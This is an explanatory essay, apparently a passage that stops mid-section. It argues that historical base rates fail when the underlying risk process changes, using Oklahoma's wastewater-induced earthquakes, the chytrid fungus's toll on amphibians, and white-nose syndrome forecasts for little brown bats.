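# When historical base rates mislead because the process that generates the risk has changed

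## What a base rate is and when it carries over to the future

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a stated class of past cases, counted per case or per year. Insurers, engineers and political forecasters use base rates to estimate what will happen next. These estimates assume that the process that produced the past cases has not changed, but sometimes it has. Oklahoma, for example, had about one earthquake a year of magnitude 3 or more between 1976 and 2007 (Insurance Journal, 2019), but 903 in 2015. A magnitude 3 earthquake is strong enough to feel locally but too weak to do damage.

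Meanwhile, oil and gas companies had increased the amount of wastewater they pumped into deep wells from 1 million barrels a day in 2010 to almost 3 million in 2014, according to the American Geosciences Institute's *Earthquakes caused by wastewater disposal and hydraulic fracturing*. Seismologists had understood since the 1960s how injection can cause earthquakes, and *Increasing seismicity in the U.S. midcontinent* (Ellsworth, Llenos and colleagues, 2015) explains the mechanism. A fault slips when the shear stress on it reaches μ(σ − P) + τ₀, where μ is the coefficient of friction, σ the stress clamping the two sides together, P the pressure of the fluid in the rock and τ₀ the cohesion of the fault. Injected water raises P, which lowers this threshold, so a fault that used to hold can slip even if the load on it stays the same.

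The national seismic hazard map, which guides American building codes, projected the historical rate of earthquakes forward unchanged for most of the central and eastern United States. After 2009, the rate in some places rose about a hundredfold.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. For Oklahoma's old average, it was the state's earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more from 1976 to 2007. The *risk-generating process* is the causes and conditions that together determine how often a harm occurs and how bad it is. In Oklahoma, these are the faults, the stress on them and the water pressure around them. A process is *stationary* if its probabilities stay the same over time, even if individual outcomes vary, as they do with a fair die. A *structural break* is a lasting change in the process, after which the old probabilities no longer hold. *Connectivity* is how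 easily a harm can pass from one population, place or system to another. For example, in the 1960s a single injection well near Denver set off earthquakes in rock as far as 10 km away.

A base rate can stop applying when an existing cause changes in amount, as well as when a new kind of cause takes over. The USGS (US Geological Survey) seismologist Susan Hough found evidence that oil production, which has involved injection in Oklahoma since the 1930s, may also have induced most of the state's significant earthquakes in the twentieth century. If so, the earlier, low earthquake rate was already partly the result of industrial activity, and it stopped applying because the amount of that activity changed.

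### The constant-rate model and the rule of three

In the simplest model of rare events, called a Poisson process, events occur independently of one another at a constant yearly rate r. The hazard map was based on this model. If we divide a period of T years into n short intervals, each has a chance rT/n of containing an event. The chance that none of them does is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rT) as n grows. An event with a rate of 0.01 a year therefore has a chance of exp(−1), or 37%, of not happening in a given century.

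Suppose T years have passed without an event. By the usual convention, we rule out any rate r that would produce no events in T years less than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = 2.996, so the upper bound on r is about 3/T. This is called the rule of three. It is also used in drug safety, with n patients in place of T years, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For separate trials, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives an exact upper bound on p, the probability of an event in each trial, from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. With n = 100, the exact bound is 2.95%, compared with 3% from the rule of three.

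A century without an event is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.03 a year, or one event every 33 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in the next decade is 26%. The 0.03 figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. The bound alone doesn't imply a 95% probability that r is below 0.03, because that conclusion would also require a view of how likely different rates were before the record began.

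This result assumes that r was the same in all hundred years and will be the same in the next one. Without that assumption, the clean record limits only the sum of the hundred yearly rates, to about 3. A rate near zero for 99 years followed by a rate of 3 in the last year fits the record as well as a steady 0.03. If the process changed ten years ago, and the earlier years hold no information about the new process, then T is 10.

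| Clean years under the present process | Upper bound on the yearly rate | Chance of an event next year, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 45% |

The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed if an event had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who read "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long.

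### Why forecasters start from base rates

Despite these weaknesses, people begin with the historical frequency mainly because the alternative tends to be worse. Psychologists distinguish the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case at hand, from the outside view, which places the case among others like it. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored in 2019. Forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer. One speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch had been in 2017.

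To see which habit goes with accuracy, the researchers trained a text classifier to recognise comparison classes (another name for reference classes) in forecasters' written reasons. Among 485 paid online workers, use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18. In four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting team, the correlation was 0.32, the highest of any text feature they measured.

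This is good evidence for the habit, but it is easy to overrate. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and people who cite base rates may simply be more careful. The project also randomly assigned forecasters to training that covered reference classes, and the training was associated with a gain of about 0.09 standard deviations. But it also covered averaging and overconfidence, so the gain can't be attributed to base rates alone. A more important limit here is that the tournament questions ran from several weeks to a little over a year, and most processes don't change in that time. The results show that base rates help when the world is roughly stationary, but they hardly test what happens when the process changes.

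Starting from the base rate has nonetheless become standard advice, for language models as well as people. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing language models as forecasters, includes instructions to anchor the first estimate on the base rate before turning to specifics. Starting there also helps when forecasters suspect that the underlying process has changed, because they have to name the cause that changed to justify a different estimate. Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that a base rate makes people spell out what is new about the present.

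### The reference class problem

A single event belongs to many reference classes, and different classes yield different probabilities, so it is not obvious which past rate to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this problem in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. Philosophers divide it into a metaphysical question, whether one of the classes is the correct one, and an epistemic question, which class a person with limited knowledge should use. Forecasters face the epistemic question however the philosophical debate turns out. *A Unifying Perspective* denies that the problem is real. Alan Hájek, whose argument *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) summarises, holds that practically every interpretation of probability faces it, and that the epistemic question will remain whatever happens to the metaphysical one.

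A base rate can depend heavily on which events are counted. Steinhardt collected wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters and divided their death tolls by the world population of the time. Since 1500, eleven events have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which gives a base rate of 2% a year. With a threshold of 10% of humanity, the rate is 0.2% a year. Either figure could be called "the historical rate of catastrophes", although the first is ten times the second.

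A reference class can also mislead because it is based on the wrong feature. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) retells an incident at a Washington club, where a woman mistook the Black historian John Hope Franklin for a staff member because the attendants were Black. Whether he wore a uniform or dinner clothes would have been a far better guide.

According to *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013), Reichenbach's own remedy was to use the narrowest class for which adequate statistics exist. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. A forecaster in Oklahoma in 2010 could have used at least three classes. The state's earthquakes since 1976 were well documented and gave a rate of about one a year. Disposal wells were a second class, and a fairly reassuring one, because most wells cause no detectable earthquake. Large wells close to a fault that is ready to slip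 were a third class, which would have been alarming, but few such cases were on record and many of the faults were unmapped. A structural break creates the same problem, because the more relevant class, here "earthquakes since 2009", has almost nothing in it at first.

### Four things that can change

One part of a process can change while another stays the same, so it helps to identify which part has changed. In Oklahoma, it was how often harms start, but how far each harm spreads can change too. Steinhardt finds that among the larger historical catastrophes, an event ten times as deadly is roughly ten times as rare. If connectivity rises, a larger share of outbreaks can become very deadly, as happened to amphibians when a skin fungus reached species with no defence against it. A count of past outbreaks would not show this change, because the number of outbreaks can stay the same.

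The tendency of separate harms to occur together can also change. Suppose two disasters each have a 1% chance of striking in a given year. If they are independent, both strike in the same year once in ten thousand years. If the first always causes the second, both strike once in a hundred years, though each disaster's own base rate is still 1%. Many past catastrophes were linked, and the worst epidemics struck populations that famine had already weakened. Similarly, Rossi (2021) notes in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that the relationships among the main economic variables changed abruptly in the recession of 2007–09.

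Finally, people may get better or worse at recording harms, and better recording looks like a rising rate. In Steinhardt's data, catastrophes appear to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. The rise shows up in every category, including famines, which better farming ought to have made rarer, so he attributes it mostly to fuller records. Oklahoma's earthquake counts might raise the same suspicion. The state's geological survey had 32 seismic stations in 2014, according to USGS's *Record Number of Oklahoma Tremors Raises Possibility of Damaging Earthquakes*, and 146 by the time of the Oklahoma Geological Survey's *Seismicity Bulletin* (2026) for January. Most of the 158 events in that bulletin were too small to feel.

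Ellsworth and colleagues used two checks, which also work for other records, to test whether better detection explained the increase. They counted only earthquakes large enough to have been recorded reliably throughout the period. They also compared the affected region with an equally large area further east, where seismologists had used the same procedures. Better detection would have raised the counts in both regions, but the eastern count stayed flat.

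A change in the underlying process can also lower a risk. In March 2015 Oklahoma's regulator ordered operators in the worst-affected area to cut the volume of wastewater they disposed of. It also had them plug the deepest parts of their wells with cement. Falling oil prices reduced disposal further, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Earthquake trends in Oklahoma and other states likely related to wastewater injection* (2017). Oklahoma had 903 magnitude 3 earthquakes in 2015, 623 in 2016, 302 in 2017 and 196 in 2018. In January 2026 it had one. The Seismological Society of America reports an estimate that the 2024 rate would have been about 2.5 times as high with only half of the plugging. A forecast that used the 2015 count as the base rate for later years would have been far too high. Catastrophic famines are a larger example. Steinhardt counts nine in the first half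 of the twentieth century and one in the second half.

### Detecting a break and weighing the old record

Anyone using an old base rate therefore needs a way to tell whether the process has changed, and a way to decide how much the old record should count if it has.

Statistical methods alone are uneven at detecting that a process has changed. *Online Change Point Detection for Multivariate Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes Time Series* (2026) describes an algorithm that learned the normal pattern of Oklahoma's earthquakes from 2000 to 2007 data, then processed the later data in order, as if it were arriving live. It signaled a change in June 2009, close to the start of the surge in earthquakes. Of two rival methods tested on the same data, one signaled a change in July 2007, before the surge began, and the other still had not done so by December 2018, after thousands of earthquakes. Knowledge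 of the mechanism could have given a warning sooner than any of these methods, because the volume of injected water was on record and the scientific literature had described the danger since 1968.

The USGS gave opposite answers to the second question within two years. Its 2014 hazard map left out recent earthquakes in 14 areas where people had induced them or where activity had jumped. Its separate 2016 forecast put strong emphasis on the earthquakes of 2015 (USGS 2016). Both choices are defensible because the map and the forecast cover different periods. The map is used for building codes and looks fifty years ahead, by which time the wells may be idle. The USGS limited the forecast to one year because commercial and political decisions could change the rate quickly, and it assumed that recent rates would "remain relatively stationary" for that long. Economists and statisticians have developed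 methods for choosing weights between none and full. The right weight depends on how likely the old process is to govern the forecast period, so it can differ between a one-year forecast and a fifty-year one.

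## Chytrid fungus and the collapse of amphibians

Disease accounts for only a small share of recorded extinctions. Fewer than 4% of the 833 plant and animal species known to have died out since 1500 have infectious disease listed as a contributing cause, according to *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment* (2006). *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) gives the exact number as 31, or about one species every 16 years worldwide. But in the past half-century a skin fungus has contributed to the decline of hundreds of species of frogs, toads and salamanders, and may have wiped out 90 of them. It spread because people moved amphibians between continents, which exposed species that had never encountered it.

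Before this, many biologists doubted that disease could drive a species extinct. *One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife* (Cunningham, Daszak and Wood, 2017) dates the first definitive published case to 1996. It concerned *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian tree snail whose last few members died of a parasite at London Zoo. Even that case is weak, because a predatory snail introduced by people had apparently already eliminated the species in the wild.

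The 4% figure is probably too low. McCallum and colleagues point out that pathogens (disease-causing organisms) are easy to miss, that little evidence survives once a species has gone, and that disease often strikes alongside more obvious causes such as habitat loss. The role of disease may also be overstated in some cases. The 2006 survey also looked at 223 critically endangered species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed as threatened by disease. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (MacPhee and Greenwood, 2013) notes that the survey found no conclusive evidence that disease played a part for the great majority of them.

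### Why a pathogen should die out before its host

The doubts also had a theoretical basis. In the simplest model of an epidemic, an infected animal passes on the infection at a rate that depends on how many susceptible animals live nearby. Let S be the number of susceptible animals per hectare and I the number of infected ones. If β measures how easily the infection passes between them, and γ is the rate at which infected animals die or recover, then

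dI/dt = βSI − γI = (βS − γ)I,

so infections decline whenever S < γ/β.

The ratio γ/β is the threshold density. Suppose an infected frog lives for 50 days on average, so that γ is 0.02 a day, and β is 0.0004. The threshold is then 50 frogs per hectare. In a forest with 500 frogs per hectare, an outbreak grows at first. Once deaths have cut the susceptible population below 50 per hectare, each infected frog infects fewer than one other on average before it dies, and the outbreak fades while some frogs are still alive. *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (2005), a review of the theory and the field evidence, reports that models of this kind predict that a parasite confined to one host species will always die out before its host.

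The prediction fails if the infection also comes from outside the population. Other species, called reservoir hosts, may carry the pathogen without much harm, or the pathogen may survive in water or soil. Either source adds a term λS to the equation, where λ is the daily chance that a susceptible animal catches the infection from outside. This chance does not fall as the population shrinks. If λ is 0.01, a frog has a 37% chance of escaping infection from outside for 100 days, whether it has 500 neighbours or none.

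Some infections also spread as well in sparse populations as in dense ones. Animals seek out mates even when few are left, so the number of contacts per animal may hardly change. The same can be true when insects carry the pathogen. The transmission term then becomes βSI/N, where N is the total population. While most animals are still susceptible, S/N is close to 1, and the infection spreads whenever β exceeds γ. This condition doesn't depend on density, so no density threshold protects the last survivors.

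Finally, a small population can die out by chance. Below the threshold, infections decline on average but don't stop at once, and if only a few dozen animals remain, the existing infections may be enough to kill them all. A drought or a bad breeding season can also wipe out a population that disease has already reduced. *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* reports that small populations and reservoirs are the explanations field studies cite most often.

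MacPhee and Greenwood think a pathogen could drive a species extinct if it had a stable reservoir, infected animals of all the critical ages and killed 50–75% of them. Even then, a single outbreak would rarely be enough, because a very deadly pathogen soon runs out of hosts. It would have to return from the reservoir year after year. The theory therefore allowed for extinction by disease, but gave a reason to expect few cases as long as most pathogens circulated among hosts that had long lived with them.

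### Christmas Island and Hawaii

The early exceptions were on islands. Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, had two native species of rat when ships accidentally brought black rats there in 1899. Within about five years the native rats were declining steeply. A parasitologist, Durham, described nocturnal animals wandering in daylight and found signs of infection with trypanosomes, single-celled blood parasites. By 1908 both native species had apparently disappeared.

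A century later, geneticists tested museum specimens collected before and after the black rats arrived. In one of the native species, they found DNA from a trypanosome common in black rats, but only in specimens collected after the arrival. For the other species the link is inferred, because all of its surviving specimens predate 1899. Nobody can now test how deadly the parasite was to either species.

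Hawaii's native birds declined in a similar way. A mosquito species that can carry bird malaria reached the islands as early as 1826, and at least 12 species of land birds disappeared around the turn of the twentieth century, about when malaria was first detected there. Several of the surviving species live only at altitudes too cold for malaria to spread. MacPhee and Greenwood report that the 2006 survey identified 18 extinctions or local disappearances of birds in which disease may have played a part, 16 of them in Hawaii.

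The worldwide base rate for birds averaged severe losses in Hawaii with almost none elsewhere. Hawaii's birds were a naive population, meaning hosts never exposed to a pathogen and without evolved or acquired defences against it. The low worldwide rate therefore depended partly on how few naive populations had yet been exposed to new diseases.

### How the fungus reached naive frogs

*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or Bd, is a chytrid fungus that lives in the skin of amphibians and releases spores that swim through water to the next host. It causes chytridiomycosis, a disease that is often fatal. Bd meets several conditions that allow a pathogen to outlast its host: it persists in streams and ponds, tadpoles carry it in their mouthparts, and some frog species tolerate heavy infections and keep shedding spores while other frogs nearby die.

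Genetic tracing points to the Korean peninsula as the place of origin of the chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd). Buttimer, Neely and colleagues (2026), in *Host Genus and Habitat Use Shape the Distribution of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis Lineages*, set out the evidence for East Asia: the ancestral lineage, or genetic branch, lives there, native amphibians tolerate it well, and the region has had no recent declines linked to Bd. Researchers have identified at least five major lineages and blame most of the declines elsewhere on the global panzootic lineage, named after the word for a pandemic among animals.

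People carried the fungus out of Asia, mainly by trading live amphibians for food, pets and laboratories. The trade in North American bullfrogs shows how this could happen unnoticed. In 1999 a frog farm near Montevideo, Uruguay, lost about 28,000 of its 30,000 young bullfrogs in under a month. Mazzoni, Cunningham and colleagues (2003), in *Emerging Pathogen in Wild Amphibians and Frogs (Rana catesbeiana) Farmed for International Trade*, found Bd in the dead frogs. They could not be sure that the fungus had killed the frogs, because they later found it repeatedly in healthy frogs on the same farm, and on six others.

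The healthy carriers were the more worrying discovery for the spread of the disease, because a frog that looks well passes a veterinary inspection. The farm's stock came from Brazil, where farmers had started the industry around the early 1970s with 300 pairs of bullfrogs from Canada. By 2003 South America was sending more than a million bullfrogs a year to the United States, most of them alive, and American inspectors had no adequate way to detect the fungus. Mazzoni and colleagues could not establish whether the breeding stock had brought Bd south or local wild frogs had infected the farm.

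Asian frogs tolerate a fungus that kills frogs in Panama and Queensland, and the usual explanation is coevolution. When a pathogen circulates for many generations, the hosts that survive it leave more descendants, and the population gradually becomes better at resisting or tolerating infection. A population new to the pathogen has not gone through this selection. Several regional lineages of Bd are mild where they have long been present but have proved deadly to hosts elsewhere, in the wild or in the laboratory.

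How deadly Bd is depends on its lineage as well as on the host. In two laboratory studies of a Brazilian frog genus, the global lineage produced heavier infections and more deaths than a lineage that had been in Brazil for over a century. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that the global lineage began as a hybrid, possibly after people brought together strains that had evolved separately. If so, trade may have helped create the virulent strain as well as spread it. A forecaster who had studied every strain of Bd in its home region could still have underestimated the danger.

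### The toll, and the dispute over it

The most comprehensive estimate of the damage comes from Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*. Drawing on the Red List of threatened species, published research and regional experts, they concluded that chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5% of all known amphibians. They counted 90 of these as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and found that another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. Bd accounts for all but one of the 501 declines, and a related fungus discovered in 2013 accounts for the other.

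| Region | Species in decline |
|---|---|
| Central America, Mexico and the Caribbean | 228 |
| South America outside Brazil | 150 |
| Brazil | 50 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 44 |
| Africa | 14 |
| North America (excluding Mexico) | 10 |
| Europe | 5 |
| Asia | 0 |

Declines were worst among species that are large-bodied, live in or near permanent water, or live in consistently wet regions, which fits a fungus that dies when it dries out. The declines peaked in the 1980s. Only 60 of the 501 species have shown signs of recovery, mostly small increases in single populations. Scheele and colleagues put the comparable figure for West Nile virus, one of the better-known wildlife diseases, at 23 bird species.

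Much of this evidence is indirect, because many species had collapsed before anyone knew the fungus existed. Where nobody had diagnosed the disease in dying animals, the researchers looked for typical signs of it, such as a sudden collapse in an undisturbed mountain stream, and graded the strength of the evidence for each species. In *Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"*, Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) called the data and methods "deficient". They argued that the published material did not justify many of the grades, and moved species down to the lowest grade, where the attribution rested only on an assessor's opinion. They did not deny that the disease had harmed amphibians, but thought it was still unknown which species it had affected, and how many.

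Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied in a *Response to Comment* that their critics had relied on a few columns of a data file and overlooked much of the other evidence, which included 454 references. They also defended using papers written before Bd was discovered. In 1989, for example, a biologist documented the decline of Australia's corroboree frog and noted that it had happened during a drought. The biologist could not have known about the fungus, but the observations remained useful after later research implicated chytridiomycosis.

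The reply is persuasive on that point, but it does not fully answer the complaint about replication. If outsiders cannot reconstruct a grade from the published material, they have to trust the experts who assigned it. Researchers also risk circular reasoning when they identify the disease by the pattern of decline they expect it to cause. The figure of 501 is best read as an expert estimate, with stronger evidence for some species than for others.

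This dispute does not change the conclusion that the old base rate failed. Ninety extinctions in about fifty years would be 1.8 a year, roughly thirty times the 0.06 a year implied by 31 extinctions since 1500. The comparison is rough, since biologists now look harder for disease and many of the 90 species are only presumed extinct. But even if nine out of ten of those attributions were wrong, amphibians alone would still have been disappearing at three times the earlier rate for all plants and animals.

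### Looking for the fungus before the frogs died

The dispute would be easier to resolve if researchers knew when Bd arrived in each place. In eastern Australia, frog populations collapsed in southern Queensland in 1978, in central Queensland in the mid-1980s and in the north from 1989. Biologists who described this sequence in 1996 suspected an unknown waterborne virus. After Bd was discovered, others cited the same sequence as evidence that the fungus had spread northwards.

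Phillips, Puschendorf and colleagues (2012) tested that claim in *There Is No Evidence for a Temporal Link between Pathogen Arrival and Frog Extinctions*. Their model assumes that no frogs carry the fungus until an arrival date T, after which a constant proportion P of them do. They planned to estimate T for three areas and compare it with the dates of the declines, but could not because the earliest frogs tested in each area already included infected ones. Bd might have arrived just before the testing began, or thousands of years earlier.

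The title is easily misread. The researchers had no usable data on when the fungus arrived, and they state that their analysis "is not evidence against the role of Bd". They showed that other scientists had used the dates of the declines as a stand-in for the arrival of the supposed cause, which makes it impossible to test whether the two coincided. They recommended working backwards through museum collections. To conclude that the fungus was absent before its first detection, they wanted at least 72 uninfected frogs from that period, enough to put the upper limit on the infection rate below 5%.

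Boyette, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this kind in Brazil in *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic*. Their site was the Boracéia Biological Station in the Atlantic Forest, where biologists had recorded drastic declines in six species of frogs between 1979 and 1982 and the apparent loss of five more. The Smithsonian Institution had kept frogs from several expeditions to the station, and the team swabbed 327 of them for the fungus's DNA: 21 from the 1940s, 209 from the 1970s and 97 from the 1980s.

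None of the 230 frogs collected before the decline tested positive for chytrid fungus, compared with 57 of the 97 (59%) collected afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the earlier infection rate runs from zero to 1.6%. The rule of three puts the upper limit slightly lower, at 1.3%, because it allows a 5% chance of error at that end instead of the researchers' 2.5%.

Old specimens can give false results, since DNA breaks down and frogs stored in the same jar can contaminate one another. The team swabbed 33 of the jars and found no fungus in any. DNA fragments from the 1970s specimens averaged 232 base pairs, longer than the 146 or so that the test needed. Two pathologists who did not know the DNA results examined skin from 55 frogs under the microscope. They saw the fungus in 22 of the 30 frogs that had tested positive and in none of the 25 that had tested negative. Of those 25, 21 were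 collected before the decline.

Among the frogs from the 1980s, 81% of those from species that had not declined carried the fungus, compared with none of the 15 from species that had. A survey of only the declining species would therefore have missed the fungus. Boyette and colleagues suggest that the unaffected species tolerated infection and acted as reservoirs. The three declining species that collectors could still find all breed on land, so they probably had little contact with infected water. Six other declining species, which breed in streams, were missing from the later collections.

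These results bear on an older disagreement about whether Bd could have caused a sudden collapse in Brazil in 1979. Museum studies had found Bd in Atlantic Forest specimens more than a century old, which seemed to rule it out, but most historical studies did not identify the lineage. At Boracéia, every 1983 sample that the team could type belonged to the global lineage, and the milder Brazilian lineage appeared only in samples from 1984 onward. An old lineage could have been present elsewhere in the forest for generations before a more dangerous one arrived. A base rate for "frogs living with Bd" would have combined the two lineages.

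Political instability and high fuel prices prevented collecting at Boracéia between 1978 and 1982, the most important years for the study. The fungus could have arrived at any time between the last sample without it and 1983, so the specimens cannot show whether it came before the frogs started dying. Other researchers argued in 2025 that climate change and extreme weather explain the Brazilian declines better. Boyette and colleagues answer that both causes could have contributed, since weather affects how the fungus spreads and how well frogs withstand it. Their data make an invasion very likely, but they come from a single site and do not measure how much of the collapse the invasion caused.

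Evidence from other places helps establish the order of events. At El Copé in Panama, biologists were already testing a healthy amphibian community when Bd appeared, and an epidemic and mass deaths followed. *Archival mitogenomes identify invasion by the Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis CAPE lineage* (Sewell, van Dorp and colleagues, 2024) examines the Kihansi spray toad, which lived only in the mist of waterfalls in one Tanzanian gorge.

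In 2000, a hydroelectric dam cut the flow of water through Tanzania's Kihansi Gorge to a tenth of its previous level, and by March 2001 fewer than 2,000 Kihansi spray toads remained. After engineers restored some of the spray, the population recovered to almost 18,000 by June 2003. It then crashed, and the species was declared extinct in the wild in 2009. Earlier studies had found no Bd in toads from before the crash, but Sewell and colleagues found a southern African lineage of the fungus in the preserved bodies of two toads that died during it. Without those specimens, the dam would have been the obvious explanation for the extinction.

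### What a forecaster could have known in 1970

A forecaster in 1970 who wanted to predict how many amphibian species disease would wipe out over the next fifty years could have used a past rate, if the extinction count published in 2006 had been available. That count gives about three species per half-century, for all plants and animals together. Even if biologists missed two-thirds of the real cases, the rate would be about nine, so incomplete records can't explain the gap between these figures and 90.

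The record of past extinctions was a reasonable description of a world in which oceans and mountains kept most host populations apart. Trade was removing that separation, which changed the process that generated the risk. Scheele and colleagues write that global trade has "recreated a functional Pangaea for infectious diseases", referring to the ancient supercontinent on which land animals could spread without crossing an ocean. The record would not have shown this change, because populations became more connected before the deaths began.

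Some of the relevant facts were already available. Durham had described the sick rats of Christmas Island decades earlier, and people knew that they were shipping live frogs between continents. A forecaster who asked why disease so rarely caused extinctions might have noticed that the known exceptions followed the arrival of new animals by ship, and that such arrivals were becoming more common. The forecaster could not have known about the fungus itself, because no biologist had identified it and nobody was testing wild frogs for it.

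A forecaster who updated the base rate every year would also have missed the change, because the detection lag for Bd, the time between the change in the process and its recognition, was about two decades. Declines began in parts of Australia and South America in the late 1970s, but scientists did not identify the fungus until 1998. Throughout the 1980s, when losses peaked, no extinction had been definitively proven to be caused by disease, so the forecaster would have seen no reason to change the rate. The lag may have been longer, since nobody knows whether Bd contributed to amphibian declines in Europe and North America in the 1950s and 1960s.

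Official responses took even longer. The first international policy measure against chytridiomycosis came in 2010, when the World Organisation for Animal Health listed it as a disease of international concern. Governments could move faster against a related species that kills salamanders, because they had already seen what such a fungus could do. Scientists discovered that species in 2013, and the United States banned salamander imports in January 2016.

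A forecaster who recognised the change still could not have known how many species would die out. The cases on Christmas Island and Hawaii were recorded because the losses were severe, but nobody keeps a list of the pathogens that reached a new place and did little harm. Without a count of introductions, the share that end in extinction is unknown. The effects of Bd have also varied widely by region. It is widespread in Europe and North America too, but only 15 of the 501 declines that Scheele and colleagues link to chytridiomycosis occurred there.

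## Bats and Tasmanian devils: forecasts made after the collapse began

Forecasters working early in a collapse have only a few years of data from after the risk changed, and they may assume that the losses of those years will continue at the same rate. Biologists made projections of this kind for the little brown bat of eastern North America and for the Tasmanian devil, a carnivorous marsupial. They projected extinction in both cases, and several of the projected dates have now arrived.

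### White-nose syndrome

White-nose syndrome is named for a white fungus, *Pseudogymnoascus destructans*, that grows on the muzzles, ears and wings of hibernating bats. Hibernating bats have to live on their stored fat until spring. The fungus thrives in the cold and makes them wake early, so they use up their fat and die. In *Experimental infection of bats with Geomyces destructans causes white-nose syndrome*, which uses the fungus's earlier name, Lorch, Meteyer and colleagues confirmed the cause by infecting bats with the fungus.

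White-nose syndrome was first recorded in North America in February 2006, at Howe Cave near Albany, New York. Within four years it had spread more than 1,200 km and reached at least 115 caves and mines. Bat numbers at infected sites fell by an average of 73% a year, with a range of 30% to 99%. Bats in Europe and Asia also catch the disease but don't die in large numbers, much as Asian frogs tolerate Bd.

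Fischer, Dumville and colleagues (2025), in *Two distinct host-specialized fungal species cause white-nose disease in bats*, traced the origin of the North American fungus by comparing 5,479 samples from 27 countries. The fungus moves so little between regions that they could use a sample's genes to place it, on average, within about 53 km of its true site. All the North American samples descend from a single clone. Using two separate methods, they placed the clone's source within the same 9 km radius in Podillia, in western Ukraine.

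Podillia has some of the longest caves in the world. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the region attracted foreign cavers and had exchanges with caving groups from upstate New York, so people were now travelling between two groups of caves that an ocean used to separate. The researchers also grew the fungus from used caving suits and harnesses. They accept that nobody may ever prove that a caver carried it to America, but the explanation is a good one, because bats rarely spread the fungus even a few hundred kilometres.

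### A forecast of extinction by 2026

Counts of little brown bats from before the collapse showed no sign that it was coming. *An Emerging Disease Causes Regional Population Collapse of a Common North American Bat Species* (Frick, Pollock and colleagues, 2010) used winter counts from 22 sites in five states, going back 30 years. Before the disease arrived, the population was stable or growing at 19 of the sites, and average growth across the region was 7% a year.

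To forecast the bats' decline, the researchers simulated a population of 6.5 million. They took normal survival and breeding rates from 16 years of tagging at one colony. In each simulated year, the disease reached a further share of the uninfected bats, based on how fast it had spread between sites from 2007 to 2009. The number of infected bats then fell at rates calculated from counts at infected sites. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times, with each run covering 100 years, and counted the bats as regionally extinct if fewer than 650 remained.

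Infected colonies had lost 85% of their bats in the first year, 62% in the second and 45% in the third. If losses continued at 45% a year, the model gave a 99% chance of regional extinction within 16 years, or by 2026. If losses fell to 10% a year and stayed there, the chance of extinction within 65 years was still above 90%. Losses had to fall below 5% a year to substantially reduce the risk over a century.

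The three years of data already showed the losses easing, and the researchers fitted a curve to them:

λ = 1 − 1.16 × exp(−0.31t),

where t is the number of years since infection and λ is the size of the population as a fraction of the year before. A λ of 1 means that the population is stable. The table applies the curve to a colony of 10,000 bats and compares it with a loss fixed at 45% from the third year onwards.

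| Years since infection | Yearly loss on the curve | Bats left, on the curve | Bats left, with losses fixed at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1,492 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 46% | 304 | 314 |
| 5 | 25% | 152 | 95 |
| 10 | 5% | 86 | 5 |
| 16 | 1% | 76 | 0 |

The two assumptions give almost the same number of bats after three years, but after sixteen, one leaves a small, stable colony and the other leaves none. Three years of counts were not enough to tell which was right, because the later part of the curve is an extrapolation. Still, losses had fallen two years in a row, which made a constant 45% the less natural assumption.

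Frick and colleagues considered five scenarios, but their headline result came from the one with the constant rate. Daley reported in the Boston Globe that the bat would probably disappear from New England within 20 years, and quoted Frick as saying, "We don't pretend to be fortune tellers" (*A common sight in night skies, bat now faces extinction in N.E.*, 2010).

By 2025, Fischer and colleagues were referring to bat species "recovering" from exposure to the fungus. They did not name the species or give counts, so it is unclear from their remark what happened to the little brown bat. Later research on Tasmanian devils allows a fuller comparison between forecast and outcome.

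### A cancer that spreads by biting

Devil facial tumour disease is a cancer that spreads when living tumour cells enter a new devil through a bite and grow there, usually on the face. Most cancers die with the animal in which they arise, but every one of these tumours descends from the cells of one devil that lived in the 1980s. The immune system normally destroys cells from another animal, but these tumours display few of the surface molecules that mark cells as foreign. Devils also vary little in the genes for those molecules, which makes the tumour harder to recognise.

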